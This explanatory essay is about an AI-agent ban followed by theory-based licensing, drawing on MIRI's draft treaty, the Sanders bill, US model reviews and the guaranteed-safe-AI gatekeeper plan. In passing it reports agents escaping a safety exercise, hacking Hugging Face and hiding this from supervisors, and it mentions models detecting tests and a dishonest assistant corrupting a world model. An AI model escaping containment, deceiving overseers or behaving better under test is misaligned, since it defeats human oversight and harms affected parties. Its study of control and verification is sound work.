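# Licensing only AI designs that fit a safety theory after a ban on AI agents

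## What an AI agent ban would stop and what could follow it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues goals by choosing and taking actions over many steps with little human direction. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a bug can read the program's files, write a change, run the tests and start again if they fail, without anyone approving each step. An agent ban would be a national or international law against building or running general AI agents, which can take on many kinds of task. It would not cover chatbots that only answer questions or programs that read X-rays. It probably would not cover self-driving cars either, because they act on their own only in one narrow domain.

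After banning AI agents, a government could wait until researchers can explain, with proofs and tested assumptions, when an AI system will act as intended, and then license only the designs that the explanation covers. No agent ban is in force anywhere, and no single proposal covers every step from the ban to the licence. Different people have proposed different parts, often for other purposes.

### Theories and architectures

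An alignment theory is a body of definitions, theorems and tested assumptions that lets engineers work out when an AI system will act as intended. The definitions make "as intended" precise enough to reason about. The theorems derive a system's behaviour from its design and training. An example would be a theorem that a system with a certain structure, trained under certain conditions, will not deceive its users. The assumptions connect the mathematics to real machines, and researchers have to test them because a theorem about an idealised system guarantees nothing about a real one that doesn't meet its assumptions. Researchers have pieces of such a theory, but nobody has one that covers the leading AI systems of 2026.

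A theory of this sort applies only to some architectures. Engineers often use "architecture" to mean the network alone, but a regulator could regulate a system's construction at three levels: the network, the training objective, and how other parts are assembled around the network.

The network is the mathematical structure that turns inputs into outputs. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer, a network that weighs each piece of a text against the others. A rule at this level might forbid networks that carry memory from one step to the next in a form inspectors cannot read.

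Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve a score called the training objective. A developer can score a network on how well it predicts the next word of a text, or on whether it completes a task such as booking a trip. A rule might permit the first objective and forbid the second, on the grounds that rewarding results produces systems that pursue them.

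The assembly is everything else: stored notes, other models, checking programs, and the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tasks and carries out its outputs. A rule for the assembly might require a separate checking program between the model and anything it can affect, such as a bank account or a power station.

A ban that covered only training would miss some agents, because a transformer trained only to predict text can later be made into one. Someone could write a short program that prompts the model for what a skilled programmer would type next, runs the answer on a computer, pastes the result back in and repeats. The network and its objective would be unchanged, but the program and network together would be an agent. A safety theory that covered only the network would therefore give little information about the finished product.

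### How developers choose designs now

Developers currently choose AI designs by performance. They try variations in the network, the objective and how the system is put together, and keep whatever scores best for its cost. They adopted the transformer this way, without needing a theory of how it would behave. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

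Developers then try to make the winning design safe by training it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour, testing it before release, and monitoring it in use. Scher and colleagues say this is difficult because an automated process, rather than an engineer, determines the model's behaviour. The process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and no one can adjust them by hand afterwards to give the system a particular goal. Users can still find inputs that get round a model's restrictions, and models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite training meant to prevent this.

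Monitoring can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a contained safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it went against their supervisors' instructions.

There is a decent case for working in this order. Researchers who study existing systems can find failures that no theorist would have predicted, and the public gets useful products in the meantime. It is also hard for any one company to change course, because a developer that waited for a better-understood design would lose customers to those that did not. Scher and colleagues describe the companies, to the extent that they worry about catastrophe, as stuck in a collective action problem in which each may prefer that everyone slow down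 but none gains by slowing down alone.

### The reversed order

A ban followed by a theory-based licence would turn this around, in four steps.

1. Ban. A law or treaty stops everyone from building or running general AI agents, so that no developer profits by going ahead while the theory is missing.
2. Theory. Researchers develop an alignment theory, and a body with the authority to do so accepts it as mature.
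3. Licence. Regulators turn the conditions in the theory into requirements that applicants can meet and inspectors can check.
4. Permitted design. Developers build systems that meet the requirements, and compete on performance only within that set.

A permitted design is one that regulators license because the accepted theory covers it, while a capability-driven design is one that a developer chooses because it performs best, whether or not any theory covers it. A design could be both if the best performer happened to be well understood, but nothing about how developers work now makes that likely.

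Others have proposed something close to opening a licensing office today, without waiting for a safety theory. Scher and colleagues reject this because nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Without a theory, the office could test finished systems and refuse the ones that failed, but it could not tell an applicant which designs would be safe in situations the tests had left out.

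The second step is the weak one. Nobody knows when a safety theory will be ready, so a ban that lasts until then might continue for decades or never end. An agent ban would also take research agents away from the people trying to produce the theory. Scher and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that a short pause would be enough because AI could automate alignment research. They reply that early systems capable of the work may themselves be misaligned, and that getting trustworthy work out of a misaligned system looks hard. This is a stronger argument against handing the whole problem to AI than against using agents to check proofs, where a separate program can confirm the answer. Without an exception for that use, a ban would slow the second step.

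After the ban, licensing could allow agents that act only within verified limits. It could also allow predictors trained to have no goals. These predictors are not agents, but they would still need a licence because scaffolding could turn them into agents.

### The nearest proposals

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. The demand for consensus is similar to the second step, licensing only designs that fit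 a safety theory, but scientists might agree on the strength of long testing without any theory. The statement also does not specify what regulators should do once scientists agree.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published a much more detailed proposal. Their paper contains a draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it without catastrophic risk. Its main instrument is a limit on the computing used in a training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and the authorities would monitor the run. Below 10^22, anyone could train freely. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft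 also lists a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the training that developers give a model after its main run.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two 2025 models whose weights anyone can download, were trained with about four and five times the permitted compute, according to estimates used by Scher and colleagues. By 2025, according to MIRI, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP, ten times the maximum. The limits are low as a precaution, according to the paper, because no one knows how much training produces a dangerous system and a limit set too high could do irreversible harm.

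A fixed ceiling on training compute also becomes less effective over time. The paper's estimate is that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. The draft therefore restricts both general-purpose training and research on making it more efficient. It would also limit medium-sized runs to approved methods. It sets conditions for lifting the ban, including a strong record in alignment research, but has no licence that depends on whether a theory covers a design.

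### Why a limit on training is not an agent ban

Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty largely out of concern about agents, systems that stop being passive tools and pursue goals of their own. The draft limits computing because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and governments can count chips much more easily than they can measure agency.

The two rules therefore cover different things. An agent ban would stop a customer from adding scaffolding to a model that finished training before the treaty came into force and running it as an agent. The draft's training limits would not, and the draft preserves access to current AI applications that are safe. The draft would, however, forbid training a new model with 10^26 FLOP purely to predict the results of chemistry experiments, unless the authorities granted an exception for specialised work. An agent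 ban would allow that model as long as nobody gave it goals or let it act. The draft's limit on post-training probably comes closest to overlapping with an agent ban, because developers do much of the training for long, independent tasks at that stage.

This difference makes an agent ban harder to enforce in one respect. Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, because controlling how people run finished models would take more invasive measures. An agent ban cannot avoid that kind of control. If a few hundred lines of scaffolding can turn a lawful predictor into an unlawful agent, the authorities have to oversee how people use models as well as how companies train them.

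### Bills and talks in autumn 2026

The US bill closest to the four steps is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Axios noted that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack, which involved agents, when he announced the plan, but the bill's permanent ban is on superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released before the text, set a lower bar by including systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The difference matters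 because a system that only matches people in many fields is much closer to what companies already sell.

Besides that ban, the bill would temporarily pause a lower tier of "advanced" AI, which Stan reports as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place, and companies would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban AI that shows certain warning signs, including the capacity to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, or modify its own functions.

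The bill provides for a pause, then rules, then a licence, but it has no safety theory on which to base the licence. The pause ends when a department is ready, whatever the state of alignment research. Most of the bill's tests concern what a system can do, and only the clause on self-modification comes close to a rule about design. A secretary might be able to write a safety theory into the rules, but nothing in the published summaries requires it.

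The bill has not passed. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance in Congress, which Republicans then controlled. By November, Democrats had won a majority, and Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) reported that the bill was gaining support, though the position of moderate Democrats was unclear. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so without a vote by early January 2027 the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress enacted safeguards. That would limit the supply of computing but leave the choice of design to developers.

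There is less in place between governments. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. MIRI lists secure channels between senior officials among the early steps toward its treaty, well before any limit on training. In the same week as the agreement with Xi, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported, and had described AI development as a race that the United States was winning.

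## How a safety theory becomes a licence condition

A regulator can write a safety requirement as a design rule, which specifies how to build something, or as a performance rule, which specifies a result and lets the builder choose how to achieve it. For fire doors, a design rule might require solid timber of a certain thickness, while a performance rule might accept any door that holds back flames for thirty minutes in a test furnace.

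A performance rule needs a test that predicts what will happen in use. The furnace is a good test because fires are fairly alike and a door cannot behave differently when it is being tested. General AI systems meet situations that no tester thought of, and a capable model may detect a test and behave better during it. Testing also happens only after the system is built, which may be too late if the system is dangerous. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

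An inspector can apply a design rule before training starts by reading the code and the plans. But the regulator needs good reason to believe that a design that follows the rule will be safe. For fire doors, that reason comes from furnace tests and a long record of fires. For AI, it would have to come from an alignment theory.

The useful part of such a theory would be a theorem of roughly this form: if a system has construction C, its developer trains it under conditions T, and it runs in surroundings that meet assumptions E, then the probability that it departs from its intended behaviour is at most p. To turn this into a licence condition, a regulator would choose an acceptable p and require applicants to show that C, T and E hold. Inspectors could check C by reading the code, but they would have to see training records or observe the training to check T. E is harder to show because it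 depends partly on what other people do. If the theorem assumes that nobody connects the system to a bank account, for example, the licence has to bind customers as well as the developer.

A rule based on this theorem would exclude some safe designs, because a design can fail the theorem's conditions and still be safe. The rule could also admit unsafe designs where the regulator can't check a condition directly and has to rely on a substitute. Suppose the theorem requires training data with no examples of deception. Nobody can read trillions of words to check, so the regulator might accept a report that filtering software found none. If the software had missed some, the developer would still get a licence.

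### Three forms of licence

A regulator could write the condition as a list of permitted methods, a required certificate, or a ban on a named property. The sample clauses below are invented for illustration.

A whitelist is a list of methods that are allowed, with everything else forbidden until the regulator adds it.

> No one may train a general-purpose AI system except with the networks and training objectives in Schedule 1. The Authority shall add a method to Schedule 1 when it finds that the accepted alignment theory covers the method.

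This is probably the easiest form to enforce, since inspectors can compare training code with a list. But if the list included transformers and text prediction, the clause would allow a developer to train a transformer on text filled with records of agents at work, and a customer could then add scaffolding without breaking the rule. It would also allow a combination of two methods that theorists had studied only separately. The clause would wrongly exclude every safe design that nobody had examined yet, and a strict inspector might refuse a listed network over a minor change that didn't affect safety.

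A certificate is a proof that a system meets a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The proof holds relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier is a procedure that checks the proof.

> No one may run a general-purpose AI system without a certificate that the Authority's verifier has accepted. The certificate must prove that the system's actions satisfy the safety specification under the world model named in the licence.

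This is a performance rule that requires a proof instead of a furnace test. A developer with an unfamiliar architecture could apply on the same terms as anyone else, although in practice the clause would favour designs that are easier to prove safe. It would wrongly admit a system for running a chemical plant if the world model left out a pipe that corrodes. It would also exclude safe systems that are too complicated for anyone to prove safe, which could include most large networks of the current kind.

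The last form names a dangerous property and allows everything that lacks it.

> No one may build or run an AI system that pursues goals. A system pursues goals if it selects actions because of their predicted effects on the world.

Read literally, this wording would outlaw a heating controller that checks the weather forecast and starts the boiler early so the house is warm by morning. It would also allow a network that had learned to pursue goals in a way no inspector could detect. The word "because" makes the rule depend on what happens inside the weights, which are still largely opaque. A regulator could instead name a design feature that would be much easier to check, such as memory that inspectors cannot read.

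Banning a property would require more of a safety theory than a whitelist does. Theorists can justify whitelisting a design by showing that it is safe, but to justify banning a property they have to show that every design without it is safe, including designs nobody has thought of. An early theory is therefore more likely to support a short whitelist than a ban on a property. A regulator could also combine different forms of licensing, for example by using a whitelist for training and requiring a certificate before anyone connects the system to a power grid.

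### The whitelist and research rules in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty already contains a whitelist of methods, though the list isn't based on a theory of alignment. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those methods. Inspectors from the United States and China would check the code at the training site, and either country could withhold approval.

A new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep the whitelist. Its Director-General would propose changes, and any member of an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could veto them. The Director-General could also make some urgent changes that take effect immediately and last thirty days, but the draft lists only changes to the computing thresholds, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research. Removing a dangerous method from the whitelist would apparently have to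 go through the ordinary process, although the technical body could pause training runs in the meantime.

The whitelist would cover two of the three levels of architecture, but not scaffolding. The draft includes networks, training algorithms and data selection among the methods for making leading models, and excludes anything that does not change a model's weights, such as prompting.

Article VIII of the draft restricts research. It covers only work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, and it lists four kinds:

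- better ways of training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly raise ability or dramatically cut the computing needed
- methods of training outside monitored facilities, or of evading the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A division of the technical body would class each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or banned. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted.

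The article also covers AI paradigms other than machine learning. An earlier version of the treaty restricted all research into them, but the November 2025 version restricts only work that would advance toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI and older symbolic methods as fields the coalition might add. They worry that banning machine learning alone would push researchers into paradigms that need far less computing, where limits on chips would not stop them.

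This complicates the plan to license designs that come out of a safety theory. Proving theorems about existing networks would probably be legal, since it does not improve anyone's training method. But if the theorems pointed to a new kind of network, its inventors would have to get through several stages.

1. The research division would have to leave the work unrestricted or class it as controlled. If it classed the work as banned, the inventors could not even publish it.
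2. The technical body would have to add the method to the whitelist before anyone trained it with more than 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do that much computing in roughly a week.
3. Any run above 10^24 FLOP would need a special exemption. The draft allows these for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe.

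The United States or China could block the design at any of these stages. The rules would also restrict the best designs most, because a safe network good enough to replace the transformer would look just like the algorithmic progress that Article VIII is meant to stop. The article would not restrict a safe network that performed much worse than a transformer, since that would not advance anyone toward superintelligence. A treaty meant to lead to theory-based licences would need an explicit exemption for work on safe designs, probably with secure facilities where theorists could build and test them.

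The ban on publishing would also face a legal challenge in the United States, where the First Amendment protects research papers as speech. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. They acknowledge that the courts have never decided whether this is constitutional. The government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

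### When a theory is mature and who decides

A computer can check a theory's proofs, but someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to show that the theory's assumptions hold for real machines. Accepting the theory too early may lead regulators to license a system that nobody can stop, but waiting too long denies the public the benefits and may cause support for the ban to collapse.

MIRI's paper suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions but leaves the details open. These conditions include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a development project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power first.

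The treaty's limits would make the record hard to build. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, where people could not recover from a failure. But during the ban, researchers could work only with models from before the treaty and small new ones. They might solve every problem they could find for ten years and still have no direct evidence about the systems the licence was for. A theory would help because a theorem can apply to systems nobody has built, but only if its assumptions hold for them.

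A panel could set a more demanding test by giving theorists unfamiliar systems, including some that opponents had built to break the theory, and asking them to predict how each would behave. Even a long run of correct predictions would not show whether the theory holds for much more capable systems, but a few clear errors would be a good reason to refuse a licence.

The decision to accept a safety theory would probably be political. In MIRI's draft, the Executive Council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place. A government would have a reason to call a sound theory immature if it was behind in AI, or to call a weak theory ready if it was ahead.

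Critics of the draft treaty say it has no exit plan. Many of them would rather let developers continue slowly under government control, and they object that restrictions on AI research would also slow safety research. Defenders answer that the treaty sets up a body that can change the limits. This body could start approving systems once developers offered credible safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In the defenders' view, anything more specific would be guesswork, and people who know more should decide later. The critics reply that once the body began approving systems, the result would be much like their own plan, so it makes sense to work out now which safety cases would count.

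This dispute stems from a disagreement about what a safety case has to show. Some critics would accept evidence of control, meaning that developers could contain a system and get useful work from it even if it were misaligned. A licence based on an alignment theory would require evidence that the system acts as intended, so a system that was merely well contained would not qualify. The defenders are probably right that nobody can write the technical test today, but a treaty could still set the procedure in advance, including who sits on the panel, what evidence they must see and what happens if they disagree.

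### Bans defined by their outcome

Some campaigners define the AI they want to ban as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The legal objection is that courts cannot enforce a rule based on that result in time, because they could establish that a system causes extinction only after it had done so, when no courts would be left. To prevent the harm, a law has to specify something that comes earlier and that an inspector can find.

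Regulators in other fields routinely act before harm occurs. Under EU data protection law, they can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data. Nuclear inspectors account for material in set quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, because that is roughly enough for a bomb. The equivalent for AI might be an AI system's measured ability to copy itself, acquire resources or deceive people systematically.

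The objection is weaker against the most detailed proposals, which mostly limit computing. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But it adds a presumption that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence, so prosecutors would only have to show that someone had broken the limits.

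With a design rule, an inspector can also see that a network is not on the whitelist before anyone has trained it, and so before it can hurt anyone.

A schedule of approved networks can still be evaded. Large companies pay as little tax as the wording of the law allows, and AI companies would hire equally good lawyers to look for gaps in the schedule. If the only penalty were a fine, some would treat it as a business expense. A regulator could keep the power to refuse a design that meets the wording but defeats the purpose, though applicants would then find it harder to know what to build.

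A design rule can also be precise but target the wrong features. The US ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, identified many guns by features such as folding stocks and bayonet mounts, while powerful semi-automatic hunting rifles stayed legal. Inspectors could easily apply the list, but many of the features had little to do with how deadly a gun was. A list of forbidden AI components could fail in the same way unless a theory connected the components to the danger. A design rule written before that theory exists might therefore be worse than a simple limit on computing, which at least roughly tracks an AI system's ability.

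### A scheme that names no architecture

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has proposed regulating AI according to a system's properties rather than how it is built. His essay *Keep the Future Human* is about closing off the most dangerous kinds of AI. In its chapter *How to not build AGI*, he says the risk is most acute in systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high intelligence.

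Anyone who built or operated a system with all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm it did even if they had not been careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies involved. In some cases executives could face criminal charges. A developer could face ordinary liability instead, which depends on fault, by showing that one of the properties was missing or reliably under control. A self-driving car would qualify for ordinary liability because it is narrow, a limited personal assistant because it is weak, and a very capable system that only answers questions because it is passive.

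Licences would come later, with higher tiers for more capable systems. Hard caps on computing would back up the scheme, initially set at 10^27 FLOP in total for any model's output and 10^20 FLOP per second while the model runs. The first figure is a thousand times MIRI's ceiling for training. Aguirre describes these caps as "relatively agnostic" about how developers build and deploy their software.

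Legislators could adopt this approach now, whereas a design licence has to wait for a theory. It would also deal with scaffolding better than a whitelist of training methods would. A customer who turned a passive model into an agent would lose the protection for passive systems, and joint liability would give the model's developer a reason to prevent that change. The weakness is that courts mostly award damages after the harm. Aguirre accepts this, and would let judges order a halt to dangerous activities and eventually rely mainly on regulation.

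The scheme may not be neutral about architecture at its highest tier, which would require quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before development begins. Nobody can give such guarantees for today's leading models, and to give them a developer would probably need an alignment theory and a design that the theory covered. Aguirre's regulators would then license much the same systems as they would under a design rule, without having to write one. They could also license a safe design that was missing from a whitelist.

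### How the US government reviews models now

The United States currently reviews the performance of individual models, without a public standard. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order applies to "covered frontier models", which are identified using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen considers the definition of a covered model both the order's most consequential provision and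 the hardest to carry out.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on July 1. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to a licence. He seems right about how the companies now have to behave.

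CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished its framework for these reviews in August but had not released it by September. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and who has been able to read it. Developers can't build to a standard they haven't seen. With a whitelist or a certificate, an applicant would at least know the requirements before spending money on training.

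The Congressional Research Service notes that companies taking part in the reviews may face closer questions about their models' architecture and training data. But officials have no accepted theory for judging the answers, and the benchmark that brings a model under review measures only its hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but inclined to deceive its users could therefore go unreviewed.

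Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would also exempt lower-cost "open" models. A theory-based licence could not exempt a model for being cheap or open, because scaffolding works on those models too.

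## Licensing systems built from a world model, a specification and a verifier

A fairly detailed engineering plan already exists for the certificate form of licence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a mathematical guarantee about its effects on the world. It argues that once a system is risky or capable enough, its developer should have to show that it is safe, as the makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. The paper is not about a ban on agents.

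Their main objection to testing is that it misses flaws. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They use bridges to show what a theory can do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a little generous to theory, because engineers also learned from the bridges that fell. People who want an agent ban fear AI failures that would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from them.

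### The three parts and their levels

The framework consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, the three parts listed in the certificate clause. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate sequences to disease, the specification would rule out sequences useful for making pathogens, and the verifier would check that the risk from each order stayed below a set limit.

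Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier on separate scales, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The scales have different lengths, so level 5 for a world model doesn't correspond to level 5 for a verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measured guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | A panel of human judges | Improvised tests |
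| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against scientists' own models | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
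| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failure seems likeliest |
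| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
| 9 | | | A proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Engineers already write good world models by hand for aircraft controllers. They probably can't do this for an economy or an ecosystem, so a computer would have to learn at least part of the model from data. A level 1 simulator might predict well on average, but nobody could tell when it was about to be wrong. The authors therefore prefer models that people can read and that include estimates of their own uncertainty.

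People are especially hard to model. One proposal is to describe a range of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and have the verifier check them all. A delivery robot would then have to be safe whichever way a pedestrian stepped. This avoids having to predict the pedestrian, but if the range is too wide, the robot can never move.

A system can satisfy a specification completely, and then it has no reason to push further. Most training scores have no maximum, so they always reward doing more. The specification still has to be accurate, because a capable system can satisfy a poor substitute for safety while doing harm. For example, if a rule for a medical chatbot measured harm by counting complaints, the chatbot could meet the rule by discouraging people from complaining.

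Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above on the verifier scale. Level 10 isn't essential, because people can trust a proof they have never read if they can read the program that checks it, which can be as short as a few hundred lines of code.

A licence would have to set a minimum level for each part, because a high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a flawless proof about a black-box simulator would establish very little about the world. Levels can also vary within one system. A developer might have an excellent model of a robot's sensors and a rough model of the people around it, and the regulator would need to know which model the proof relied on.

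### What the certificate would guarantee

A regulator could write the guarantee as a bound:

> For every starting condition s in a stated family S, the probability of harm is at most p.

A guarantee "for every" starting condition is much stronger than a test result, which covers only the cases somebody tried. A proof can cover infinitely many starting conditions at once, just as a proof about even numbers covers all of them. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) points out that scaffolding widens the gap between testing and proof, because users can connect a model to itself and to other software in far more ways than anyone could test.

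The guarantee applies to one combination of system, world model, specification and verifier. If the developer retrains the system, or the regulator corrects the world model, the certificate no longer applies. The developer can use any training method, because the proof is about the finished system. Inspectors could therefore check it without the training records they would need if the proof depended on how the system was trained.

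But the proof, like a test, comes only after training. If training itself could be dangerous, the regulator would need a second rule for that stage, such as a limit on computing power or a requirement to train in a secure facility.

### The gatekeeper workflow

The most detailed plan for building such a system comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its Safeguarded AI programme set out to build a gatekeeper, a component that lets an AI system act only within verified limits. In Dalrymple's 2024 version of the plan, the work would run roughly as follows.

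1. Experts write the world model with help from frontier models, the most capable general AI models available. The AI models extract data from spreadsheets, drawings and scientific papers and propose equations, which teams of people audit.
2. The people affected decide what risk is acceptable, and AI models help turn that decision into a formal specification.
3. Developers adapt a frontier model into a controller that is easier to verify. For example, they can remove some of its weights or train a second network to imitate it. They can also block actions during training that the verifier would reject.
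4. Other adapted frontier models search for a proof that the controller stays within the bound. If the verifier finds a case where the controller fails, developers can add it to the training data.
5. A small program checks the proof and accepts or rejects the certificate. Engineers have already proved that this program itself works correctly.
6. The controller goes into use alongside a monitor, which compares incoming data with the world model. If verification fails during use, a backup controller takes over. The backup performs worse, but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

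The first four steps rely heavily on frontier models, and the controller itself is a modified frontier model. Nobody has a theory that explains how those models behave, so a regulator would license the assembly rather than the network. A whitelist of networks and training objectives would suit this plan badly, because the regulator would have to either approve a network that no theory covers or forbid the tools for building the gatekeeper.

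The regulator wouldn't have to trust the frontier models, as long as people audited the output of the first two steps and the checker worked. The checker would reject a false proof even if the model searching for proofs were trying to cheat. A dishonest assistant could do more damage in the first step, where it might leave a danger out of the world model and auditors might not notice.

An agent ban would need an exemption for AI that searches for proofs, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version that could reasonably qualify. It would interact only with a theorem prover and be trained only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world. The assistants in the first step could not work under the same restriction, because their job is to describe that world.

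Dalrymple wanted early trials in areas that scientists already understand and can measure, and where small errors do not grow quickly into large ones. The examples include balancing an electricity grid and managing a supply chain. Most of these uses are narrow, so an agent ban would not cover them, and the first certificates would probably go to systems that didn't need a licence. The general agents that the ban did cover would deal with strangers, markets and the whole internet, which are much harder to model.

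### A certificate worked by hand

A small example shows what a certificate contains and how it can go wrong. Suppose an AI system controls a backup battery. In the world model, the battery's reserve rises by 1 unit each hour with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 unit with probability 0.4. The specification defines harm as the reserve reaching 0, and allows at most a 2% chance that this ever happens from any starting level of 10 units or more.

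The certificate is a formula that gives each reserve level x a danger score:

> V(x) = (2/3)^x

The score is never negative, and it equals 1 when the reserve is 0. The checker also has to confirm that the score never rises on average from one hour to the next. Starting from level x, the average score an hour later is

> 0.6 × (2/3)^(x+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(x−1) = (2/3)^x × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)^x

which is exactly the score at the start.

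This is enough to limit the risk. If 10,000 identical batteries all start at level 10, each has a score of (2/3)^10, or about 0.0173. The scores add up to about 173, and on average that total never rises. Each battery that runs out contributes 1 to the total, and no battery contributes less than 0, so on average at most about 173 of the 10,000 ever run out. The risk from level 10 is therefore at most about 1.7%. Higher levels have lower scores, so the same certificate covers every starting condition in the family.

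A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. Dalrymple lists a more elaborate kind among the certificates the programme could use. Checking the formula here takes only a line of algebra, but someone had to think of it.

Suppose the world model is slightly wrong, and the true chance of a rise is 0.55. The risk from level 10 is then (0.45/0.55)^10, or about 13%, nearly eight times the certified figure. If the true chance is 0.5, the battery is certain to run out eventually. In both cases the proof is still valid, so checking it again would not reveal the mistake, which is in the world model.

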